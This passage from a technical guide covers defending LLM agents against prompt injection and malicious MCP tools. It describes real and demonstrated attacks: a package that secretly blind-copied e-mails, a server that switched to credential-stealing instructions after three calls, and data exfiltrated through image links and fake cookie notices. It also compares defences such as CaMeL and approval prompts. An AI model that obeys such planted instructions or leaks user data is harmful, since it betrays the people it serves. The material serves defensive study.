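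4. The host asks the user to confirm. The confirmation box shows an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", and the user has to scroll right to see the rest.

The agent never called the fact tool, and the messages left through WhatsApp itself, so isolating the attacker's server would not have helped. Some hosts showed users the original description but did not notify them when it changed. The user could have refused the message, but people who rely on their contact list may not notice a wrong number.

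This was a demonstration by security researchers, who reported no real victims.

### The postmark-mcp package

The postmark-mcp case was a real attack. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark, a service that delivers e-mail for other companies' software, published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the developer had copied Postmark's own public code, and the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every e-mail to an address the developer controlled. Postmark confirmed the sequence and said it was not involved with the package.

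Koi reports that nothing else changed in that version. The agent called the tool to send an e-mail, and the tool sent it and returned a success result. A host that compared the tool's old and new descriptions would have found no difference.

The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations used the package and that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day, but describes this as a guess. The estimate assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 e-mails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may be repeat downloads by the same user.

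The package had also been harmless for a much shorter time than 15 harmless versions might suggest. The Hacker News dates its upload to 15 September, and OSV, a public database of software flaws, listed it as malicious on 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). All 15 therefore appeared within 11 days. A developer who judges a tool by its number of releases should also look at their dates.

The package's developer deleted it from npm after Koi got in touch. This prevented new installations, but existing ones would continue to copy e-mails until users uninstalled the package.

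### Changing after the third call

A supplier can change a tool's description after approval without updating the server's code if the server holds two sets of descriptions from the start. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes such a server, which Pillar Security found in August 2026. It offers one tool that formats text and another that summarises it. The server counts each client's tool calls, and after the third it returns new descriptions containing instructions for the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who read the original descriptions and tried each tool once would see nothing wrong.

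On 10 August, one GitHub account proposed 23 changes to other people's software projects in 74 minutes, most of them to add this server to a project's settings. None of the projects had merged the change when Pillar Security checked. The campaign was a real attempt at theft, but Fogel reports no victims.

### Change notices and cache lifetimes

In MCP, a host can subscribe to change notices, and a server that supports them should send one whenever its tool list changes. The notice doesn't describe the change, so the host has to request the list again and compare it with the old one.

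Some hosts have ignored these notices. A feature request on Cursor's user forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, reports that Cursor's command-line program and Anthropic's Claude Code did not fetch the new list until the user restarted the session. The users wanted their new tools sooner and weren't complaining about security. Ignoring notices only delays a malicious change, though, because the altered description in the WhatsApp demonstration also arrived at a restart.

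The July 2026 version of MCP added cache lifetimes, which Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) explains. With each tool list, the server sends a number of milliseconds, ttlMs, for which the host may reuse the list. The list counts as fresh while

now < t_received + ttlMs

If a list with a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds arrives at 9:00, the host can reuse it until 9:05. If a change notice arrives at 9:02, the host should immediately treat the list as out of date. A lifetime of zero means the host may fetch the list every time it needs it.

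The lifetime is a "freshness hint, not a guarantee", and the server may change its tools before the lifetime ends. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced lifetimes presents them as a way to avoid unnecessary requests, as web browsers do by storing pages. They work well for that purpose, but they aren't a security measure.

Neither feature protects a host from a dishonest supplier, who can leave out the notice and choose any lifetime. Fetching the list more often may bring a malicious description into the context sooner, unless the host checks it first. The Model Context Protocol rules forbid a server from changing its tools as a side effect of other requests, but the server in the August campaign did so anyway after three calls. The rules on tools and caching don't require the host to compare a new list with the approved one or to ask the user again.

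The US National Security Agency (NSA) criticised this gap in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), two months before the July version came out. It found that even where a host has an approval process, a trusted server's capabilities or access to data can often change without approval. Users are often unaware of such changes and are not asked for consent, so a service that was harmless when approved could later reach sensitive data without review. The agency gives no figures for how often this happens. It also lists the WhatsApp demonstration among its examples of real-world security issues, although that attack took place only in a test.

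### Judging a tool by trial calls

A host might try a new tool a few times before using it for anything important. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, studied tools designed to pass such a trial. They built 1,970 episodes from tasks in five existing benchmarks. In each episode, an agent makes three trial calls and then proposes a final one, and a detector decides whether the final call should run. The malicious tools have the same interface as harmless ones, behave plausibly during the trial, and do harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition. For example, one search tool turns harmful when a call exports the results with cross-checking switched off and a few other settings also match.

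Yan and colleagues built a detector called VISTA-Guard, which summarises the trial calls as counts of suspicious signs, such as warnings and results that refer to the wrong object. A language model trained on other episodes reads this summary and the parameters of the final call, then estimates how risky the call is. The detector rejects the call if the estimate is above a threshold.

To measure performance, they take the average of the share of malicious calls blocked and the share of normal calls accepted, then subtract a penalty for each kind of error. Let A be the percentage of malicious calls that the detector accepts, R the percentage of normal calls that it rejects, and ρ the cost of accepting a malicious call:

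score = max(0, [(100 − A) + (100 − R)]/2 − ρA − R)

They set ρ to 1.5, which simplifies the score to

score = max(0, 100 − 2A − 1.5R)

A detector that accepts every call has A = 100 and R = 0. The formula gives 100 − 200 = −100, so the score is 0. A detector that rejects every call has A = 0 and R = 100. The formula gives 100 − 150 = −50, so the score is also 0. A hypothetical detector that accepts 10% of malicious calls and rejects 20% of normal ones scores 100 − 20 − 30 = 50.

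The table compares these with some of the measured results. "In domain" means held-out episodes from the same benchmark. "Out of domain" means 9,216 episodes from two other benchmarks, with kinds of tools that were not in the detector's training data.

| Detector | Malicious calls accepted (%) | Normal calls rejected (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
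| Imaginary mixed policy | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| VISTA-Guard, in domain | 4.2 | 5.0 | 84.2 |
| Simple text classifier, in domain | 9.1 | 17.7 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as an untrained judge, in domain | 22.2 | 80.4 | 0 |
| VISTA-Guard, out of domain | 2.4 | 25.5 | 56.9 |
| Simple text classifier, out of domain | 1.6 | 31.0 | 50.3 |

VISTA-Guard did well on familiar kinds of tools, although its score ranged from 60.8 to 100 depending on which episodes the researchers held out. On unfamiliar tools, it blocked nearly all the malicious calls but also rejected a quarter of the normal ones, and users of the office assistant would soon switch off a check that stopped that many legitimate e-mails. VISTA-Guard's lead over the simple classifier also shrank from 29 points to under 7. Much of its advantage therefore seems to depend on having seen similar tools before.

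The score has limits as a guide for developers. It can't go below zero, so GPT-5.4 scores the same as a system that accepts every call, even though it blocked over three quarters of the malicious ones. GPT-5.4 also had no training on these episodes, so its zero is weak evidence against using large models for this task. The right cost depends on the tool. One percentage point of accepted malicious calls lowers the score only a third more than one point of rejected normal calls, which seems far too little for a tool that can send money. Yan and colleagues tried costs from 0.5 to 3, and VISTA-Guard kept its lead, with in-domain scores between 88.5 and 77.9.

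A more serious limitation is that the malicious tools often produced suspicious results during the trial. In one example from Yan and colleagues, two of the three trial calls reported that a checksum, a code used to detect altered data, had changed unexpectedly. When they trained the detector on the final call's parameters alone, it rejected 89% of normal calls. The detector therefore relies on the malicious tool producing suspicious results before it attacks. The extra line in postmark-mcp produced none, so this kind of detector would have had little evidence against it.

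Longer trials help detect malicious tools that leave signs in the trial record. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 judged tools from that record alone. It accepted every call after one or two trial calls. After three, it blocked 56% of malicious calls and rejected 29% of normal ones, and it did best after six. But an attacker who knows the length of the trial can delay the attack until the trial ends. The server in the August campaign switched its descriptions just after the third call, so a three-call trial would have missed the switch unless the host then fetched the tool list again.

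### What each check would have caught

Developers can use four main kinds of check on approved tools. Version pinning means installing one exact version without automatic updates. A hash lets the host detect any change in a text or file. A signature shows who approved the text or file. A behavioural recheck calls the tool again and examines what it does. The table applies these checks to the three cases and to a remote server whose supplier secretly changes its code.

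| Check | WhatsApp demonstration | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | August 2026 campaign | Remote code changes, description doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | No, the same code supplied both descriptions | Yes, if pinned to an earlier version | No, the same code supplied both descriptions | No |
| Hash of the descriptions | Yes, at the second start | No | Yes, if the host fetches the list after the third call | No |
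| Hash of the code | No | Yes | No | No, the host never receives the code |
| Signature | No, if the attacker signs both descriptions | Only if the host insists on Postmark's signature | No, if the attacker signs both sets | No |
| Behavioural recheck | Only if it includes the descriptions | Yes, if it includes the mail provider's log | Yes, if it is long enough and includes the descriptions | Sometimes |

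**Version pinning** is the easiest of these to set up. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have prevented the theft, but a developer who first installed the package after 1.0.16 came out would have pinned the malicious version. Waiting before each update also helps. The public warning about postmark-mcp came within 11 days of the package's first upload, so a host that waited two weeks before installing any new version would never have run 1.0.16. The wait also delays security fixes, so someone has to watch for urgent ones.

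Hashing the descriptions is the most direct defence against a rug pull. At approval, the host stores a hash of each tool's complete entry, including its parameters and annotations. Whenever it fetches the tool list again, it hashes the entries and compares the results with the stored hashes. The host should also hash any prompts the server offers, because the server in the August campaign put malicious instructions in those too. Fogel recommends that hosts show users any change and require a new approval before the changed tool can influence a sensitive action.

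Correcting a spelling mistake changes a hash just as an attack does, so frequent updates can cause approval fatigue. The host can avoid some approval requests by continuing to give the model the approved description, even if the server sends a new one. If the supplier has changed the parameters, calls may start to fail, and the host can then show someone the differences.

There is little evidence on how well description checks work by themselves. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, combined them with limits on tool calls and a second model that reviewed descriptions. Unsafe calls fell from as much as 36% of trials to 15%. These figures cover several kinds of attack and all three defences, so they don't show how much the description checks contributed. An exact comparison should catch every changed description that the host fetches,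 but the host still has to block the change or send it to a competent reviewer.

**Hashing the code** works when the tool runs on the user's own machine. The host can confirm that the package is the one somebody reviewed, but not that the review was sound. Code that downloads further instructions from the internet can also change its behavior while its hash stays the same.

When code runs on the supplier's server, the host can hash only the descriptions and results it receives. The supplier of a remote e-mail sender could add the line from postmark-mcp without changing the description, its hash or the reply "message sent". Hashing the supplier's published source code wouldn't help, since the server may run different code. The NSA advises organisations to run their own copy of an MCP server when it handles private data, which gives them code they can pin and hash.

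Signatures work best against impersonators. A host that accepted only packages signed by Postmark would have refused every version of postmark-mcp, but one that accepted any valid signature could have approved version 1.0.16 like the others, since the same developer published them all. The NSA also recommends signing individual MCP messages and giving them expiry times, which prevents an intruder from altering a message in transit or resending an old one.

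Of these checks, only **behavioural rechecks** can reveal a change in remote code. To test an e-mail sender, the developer could send a message to a mailbox the company owns. A blind copy would not show in the delivered message, so the developer would also have to check the mail provider's log, where Koi advises affected users to search. Tests should resemble ordinary work and happen at unpredictable times, because a tool that detects a test can work normally until it is over.

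If the supplier of a remote e-mail-sending tool also delivers the mail, the company may have no independent log to inspect. The supplier has to receive each message to send it, and can keep a copy that the host cannot detect. The developer can still decide which messages go through that tool.

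## Limiting what a misled model can do

Vetting tools, checking results and training models all make an agent harder to mislead, but some attacks still succeed. A developer can prepare for them by assuming the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and building the host so that little harm results.

### Three capabilities that allow theft

The simplest rule of this kind comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can tell such an agent to fetch the private data and send it out, but the theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

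Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's work. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised. The third property is broader than Willison's, which covers only outside communication, so Meta's rule also applies to an attack that makes the agent delete mail without stealing anything.

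The office assistant's four tools compare as follows.

| Tool | Brings in untrusted content (A) | Reaches private data (B) | Communicates outside or changes something (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes | No | Yes, through the query |
| Calculator | No | No | No, if it runs without network access |
| Mailbox reader | Yes | Yes | No |
| E-mail sender | No | No | Yes |

The mailbox reader supplies two of the capabilities, and the e-mail sender supplies the third. Web search can also supply the third, because a planted instruction could make the agent search for a password it found in the mail. Only an attacker who can see the queries would benefit, so a search tool is less dangerous than one that opens any web address.

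A misled model may be able to leak email even if its only tool is a mailbox reader. Willison (2023) points out in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that a model can put stolen text into the web address of an image. If the host displays the image in the assistant's answer, loading it sends the text to the attacker's server. The host therefore has to block unfamiliar images and links as well as control the tools.

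The Model Context Protocol's post on annotations concludes that this risk is a property of the session, not of any single tool. Users often combine tools from several servers, so the developer of a mail-searching tool can't know whether it will be used alongside one that sends data out.

Meta describes three ways to bring an e-mail agent within its rule. The agent can read only messages from trustworthy senders, but that wouldn't have stopped the attack from the supplier's hijacked account. It can work without sensitive data, which suits a test environment but not a real mailbox. The third option, and the only practical one for the office assistant, is to send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft.

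An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, the assistant could look up an exchange rate, then lose access to web search and e-mail sending before it opens the mailbox. An instruction from a web page may still be in the context, but the assistant can't send anything out. Meta adds that its rule doesn't protect against lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer.

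### Fixing the plan before reading

Some designs let an agent keep all three capabilities but make it choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six patterns for building more restricted agents. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

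| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing to the model, which also can't use what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before any tool runs, and the host allows only those | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an e-mail |
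| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Two models | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Change the values that go into planned calls |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Change the values that go into planned calls |
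| Context minimisation | The host removes the user's request from the context once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query but not the wording of the answer |

The last pattern deals with malicious text in the user's own request, which the user may have pasted from a website without reading it.

The two-model pattern comes from Willison's 2023 post. It uses a privileged model with tools, a quarantined model without tools, and a controller, which is ordinary software.

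1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest message. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the message to the quarantined model, which writes one.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
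5. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

Only the quarantined model reads the message, and it can't send anything, so it can't carry out a command in the message to forward ten e-mails. It may pass an answer back directly only when the controller can verify the answer, for instance by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text removes the protection.

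### Tracking where each value came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in the two-model pattern. If the plan requires an address from an e-mail, the quarantined model has to find it, and an instruction planted in the e-mail can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan exactly but sends the message to the attacker.

Their design, CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), checks the values as well as the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

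1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a set type, such as an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
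5. Before each tool call, a policy written by a developer examines the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. The host can also ask the user.

Suppose the user says, "Take the accountant's address from Anna's latest e-mail and send the accountant our invoice total." An attacker has forged that e-mail, listing the attacker's address as the accountant's and adding an instruction for AI assistants to forward the last ten messages there too.

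| Stage | Ordinary loop | Two models | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | The model decides to open Anna's e-mail | The plan is complete: read, find the address, send the total | The same plan, written as a program |
| Reading | The whole e-mail enters the context of the model that has tools | The controller stores the e-mail where the planner can't see it | The same, with a label showing that the e-mail is untrusted |
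| Finding the address | The model accepts the attacker's address | The quarantined model returns the attacker's address | The same, and the address inherits the label |
| Forwarding ten messages | The model may obey | The plan has no such step | The program has no such step |
| Sending the total | It goes to the attacker | It goes to the attacker | **The policy finds that the recipient came from untrusted text and isn't a known contact, so the interpreter stops the call** |

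The interpreter can stop the call without recognising the e-mail as a forgery. It would also stop the call if Anna had really written the message and the accountant were new, because the genuine address would carry the same label. The user would then have to approve a legitimate e-mail, or the task would fail.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's designers say that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that researchers use to test injection attacks. That describes its security fairly, but later tests by other teams show that it leaves many ordinary tasks undone. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but this version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which keeps the usual loop, completed 59.

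In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL with and without its policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without attacks. Some of the attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no policies | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
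| GPT-5.2, with policies | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, no policies | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, with policies | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

The policies cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The loss occurred with both models, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks.

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks even without policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a list of recent transactions. The policies prevented the few remaining attacks but made the system much less useful. These results probably understate the policies' value, though, because an attacker who knows that the target uses CaMeL would concentrate on changing values in planned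 calls, which only the policies can stop.

### Designs from 2026

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the program before any tool runs. It classifies each value by origin, in the order

trusted < user < untrusted < qllm

where "qllm" means that the quarantined model produced the value. A value y computed from x₁, …, xₙ gets the highest class among them:

prov(y) = max(prov(x₁), …, prov(xₙ))

A checking program then follows every path the plan could take and looks for a violation, such as a payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. In the accountant example, CaMeLoT could reject the plan before the assistant opened Anna's e-mail. However, it couldn't check at that stage whether the address was a known contact's, so CaMeL's own checks still have to handle rules that depend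 on actual values.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. When handling loops, it covers paths that the program would never take, so it may reject some safe plans.

Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret and the program can send it out, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language with a machine-checked proof that untrusted or secret values can't influence protected ones in such ways, except where the program explicitly allows it.

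The banking agent Randori lets its privileged model declare, before seeing any outside data, that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a particular purpose. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Removing this exception for untrusted values cut completed runs from 36 to 30 on one model and from 31 to 26 on another.

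Other designs keep the ordinary loop and check each call as it comes. Sequeira and colleagues' Agent-Sentry learns what an agent normally does from records of its earlier runs, including where each value in a call came from. It blocked 94.3% of the injections that would have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. Nobody has to write policies for it. However, the agent reports where its values came from, whereas CaMeL's interpreter tracks them independently. A misled agent might report a false origin, so Agent-Sentry doesn't rely on these reports alone.

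*Kairos* (2026) describes a system that enforces its rules at the boundary between the agent and the outside system. With one open-weight model, the protected agent completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks and the unprotected one 87.0%. On more open-ended tasks, the two did about equally well without attacks (51.7% and 53.3%), but under attack the protected agent completed far fewer of the user's tasks (37.1% versus 55.5%).

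### What a fixed plan cannot handle

A tool can still return a false answer under any of these designs. If a web search returns last year's exchange rate, CaMeL can label the rate as coming from the web, multiply by it and give the user the wrong total. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes the information that influenced an action from the evidence that supports it, and tracking records only the first. False summaries are outside Agent-Sentry's scope because an attack that changes only the agent's answer produces no tool call to block.

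Sometimes the user asks the agent to act on whatever a document contains. Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment it specified. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Blocking every payment based on a file would have stopped the attacks but also made the user's task impossible. CaMeL's threat model excludes this kind of attack.

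The privileged model also needs the tools' descriptions to write its plan. A poisoned description could therefore corrupt the plan before the model has read any untrusted results. CaMeL's policies may still block a harmful call, but the host should vet descriptions as carefully as it would for an ordinary loop.

Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads cause a different problem. The user might ask the assistant to "deal with the supplier's latest message", which could require a reply, a calculation or nothing. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The table gives results with GPT-4o.

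| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 |
| Tool Filter, which picks the tools at the start | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Progent, which updates tool permissions during the run | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can revise the plan | 30.0 | 0.8 |

CaMeL also scored zero with the other three models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score means little, since an agent that can't complete the user's tasks will seldom complete the attacker's. Tool Filter failed because it removed tools that seemed irrelevant at first but were needed later. Any router that chooses tools before the work begins can make this mistake. DRIFT offers the best compromise of the four, though it still completes far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

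A plan can allow for surprises if it includes a branch for each one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, meaning that the separated agent completed 57% of the 109 tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation, when given five attempts at each. On a single attempt, it completed 28.4%.

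Attackers can also exploit the branches in a plan. Plans for browsing usually include a step that closes any cookie notice. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model mistook it for a real one. The agent then followed a branch of its own plan, clicked on the notice and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught some fake notices but missed others.

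### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a program can use. If the office assistant's calculator runs in a sandbox with no network access, even malicious code in the calculator can't send anything out. A sandbox helps much less with the e-mail sender, whose purpose is to communicate with outsiders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox for any agent that runs code, but warn that private data can still leak through the results the code is allowed to return.

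Narrow permissions limit what a tool can do even when a misled agent calls it. The mailbox reader could have access to only one folder, and the e-mail sender could accept only addresses in the company's directory. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

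Permissions have to cover the details of each tool call, because tools that are harmless alone can do harm together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is only allowed to find and move files. A planted instruction could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests permissions enforced outside the model. The test inserts the malicious call directly, as if an attacker had already taken control, so it measures the enforcement and not the model's resistance. The restrictions reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use, much less than CaMeL did in the tests above. However, few users may choose such limits themselves. Only about 17% of users of GitHub's MCP tools turn on read-only mode, according to Model Context Protocol's post.

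### Whether people read approval requests

Meta's rule and CaMeL both fall back on asking the user, so their safety depends partly on whether users read the requests. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information for a sensible decision. For instance, a request to run a setup script may not show what the script does.

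Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. A host that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as evidence of trust and begin approving risky actions automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue as a central weakness. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Some of these users may be watching the work instead of approving each step, which can catch a mistake early but may not stop an e-mail before it is sent.

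This evidence shows that people stop reading requests, but not how many more harmful actions they approve as a result. The idea that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them is still a hypothesis to test in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). The paper recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also recommends making actions reversible, which works for an edited file but not for a stolen password.

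When the host does ask for approval, it should show the user the information needed to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes turning the recorded origin of data into evidence that a person can check. In the accountant example, the host could show that the address isn't in the company's directory and comes from an e-mail that arrived this morning. A user is much more likely to question that request than one that only reads "Allow send_email?" The host must then run exactly the call the user saw, since an attacker may otherwise change it after approval.

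### Permissions that change during a run

Another weakness of fixed permissions is that they stay the same after an agent reads a stranger's e-mail, even though the agent then deserves less trust. Shi and colleagues call this the trust-authorization mismatch in their 2025 review of agent security.

They propose comparing trust with risk before each action a:

SMR(a) = T(B, I) / R(P), where T(B, I) = T_B × T_I

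SMR is the safety margin ratio. T_B is the trust in what the agent currently believes, T_I is the trust in what it intends, and R(P) is the damage the action could do. The host runs the action if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, asks the user if it is between the lower and upper thresholds, and refuses if it is below the lower one.

Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 1.5, T_I is 0.9, and reading a stranger's e-mail lowers T_B from 0.9 to 0.3. Trust then falls from 0.81 to 0.27. These numbers and the risks below are invented.

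| Action | Risk | Before reading the e-mail | After reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a total | 0.1 | 8.1, run | 2.7, run |
| E-mail a colleague | 0.25 | 3.24, run | 1.08, ask |
| E-mail an unknown address | 0.5 | 1.62, run | 0.54, refuse |

The ratio describes sensible behaviour, but a developer has to choose every number in it. A slightly different estimate of trust could turn a refusal into a request for approval.

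Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever break a fixed set of permissions. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is the provably impossible task of predicting whether any given program will eventually stop. A host can still enforce the permissions by refusing a forbidden call when the agent makes it. Calls that look harmless separately are harder to judge, and the host needs a record of what the agent has already read to judge them.

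In a simpler version that needs no estimates, the host marks a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, and from then on requires approval for anything that could send data out. But the office assistant reads mail in most sessions, so its user would have to approve nearly every message it sends. Tracking individual values, as CaMeL does, can avoid many of these requests. If the user gives Anna's address and the text of a message, the host can send it without asking, even if the assistant has just read a stranger's e-mail.

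## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Each of the office assistant's safeguards depends on conditions that may not hold. Blocking e-mail to unknown addresses, for example, protects the user only if the host checks every call and the company's directory contains no address that an attacker controls. A developer can test such conditions by deliberately breaking them in a copy of the system with invented mail and accounts, and recording what the assistant does.

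### A test procedure

1. List every source of text that can reach the model's context. For the office assistant, these are the standing instructions, the four tool descriptions, the user's requests, e-mails, web pages, the calculator's results and any notes saved from earlier sessions. Printing the whole context from a real run is a quick way to find forgotten ones.
2. Write down what the host assumes about each source, in a form that a test could disprove. "E-mail is safe" is too vague. "No text in an e-mail can make the assistant write to an address outside the directory" is specific enough.
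3. Break one assumption at a time. The tester might change the exchange rate in a search result, add a false rule to the calculator's description or put an instruction in an e-mail. The log should confirm that the model read the altered text, because an attack in an unopened e-mail tests nothing.
4. Run a matched normal case for each altered one, with the same request and tools but harmless text. Some normal cases should contain instructions the user does want followed, or a safeguard that blocks every instruction will appear to cost nothing.
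5. Measure harm from the host's log and the final state of the accounts, not from the agent's own report. For false tool results, the adoption and override rates measure harm.
6. Change the attacks in response to whatever the safeguards stop, and try again.
7. Repeat the tests when the model, a tool or the standing instructions change.

The tester should run both kinds of case with the safeguard on and off.

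| | Normal text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard off** | How much work the assistant can do | Whether the attack works at all |
| **Safeguard on** | How much of that work it still does | How much harm gets through |

A useless safeguard can look excellent if the results don't show how often the attack succeeds without it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have scored well. One of them, DRIFT, cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, a large loss when there were so few successful attacks to prevent.

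### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a safeguard on a published set of attacks. These attacks do not adapt to the defence, whereas a real attacker whose first e-mail fails can write another. A defence can therefore score well by recognising the wording of the published attacks, which its designers may even have used to build it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others aim to stop users from getting harmful material out of a model. Several kinds of automated attack worked in a loop, trying an attack on the defended system, scoring the result and using the score to write the next attempt. More than 500 people also attacked defences in an online contest. Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12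 defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero.

Ma and colleagues built a cheaper version that a developer could run routinely. A language model uses the success rates of earlier attempts, its only feedback, to suggest why they failed and write a new one. It gets six rounds for each of the attacker's goals. The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks in both studies. Ma and colleagues' figures are for GPT-4o-mini.

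| Defence | How it works | Tested by | Fixed attacks (%) | Adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks where text came from | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1 | Over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1 | Over 95 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Nasr and colleagues | 2 | 96 |
| PIGuard | Classifies tool results | Ma and colleagues | 0.0 | 28.0 |
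| DataFilter | Removes instructions from tool results | Ma and colleagues | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| DRIFT | Plans first but can revise the plan | Ma and colleagues | 2.6 | 6.4 |

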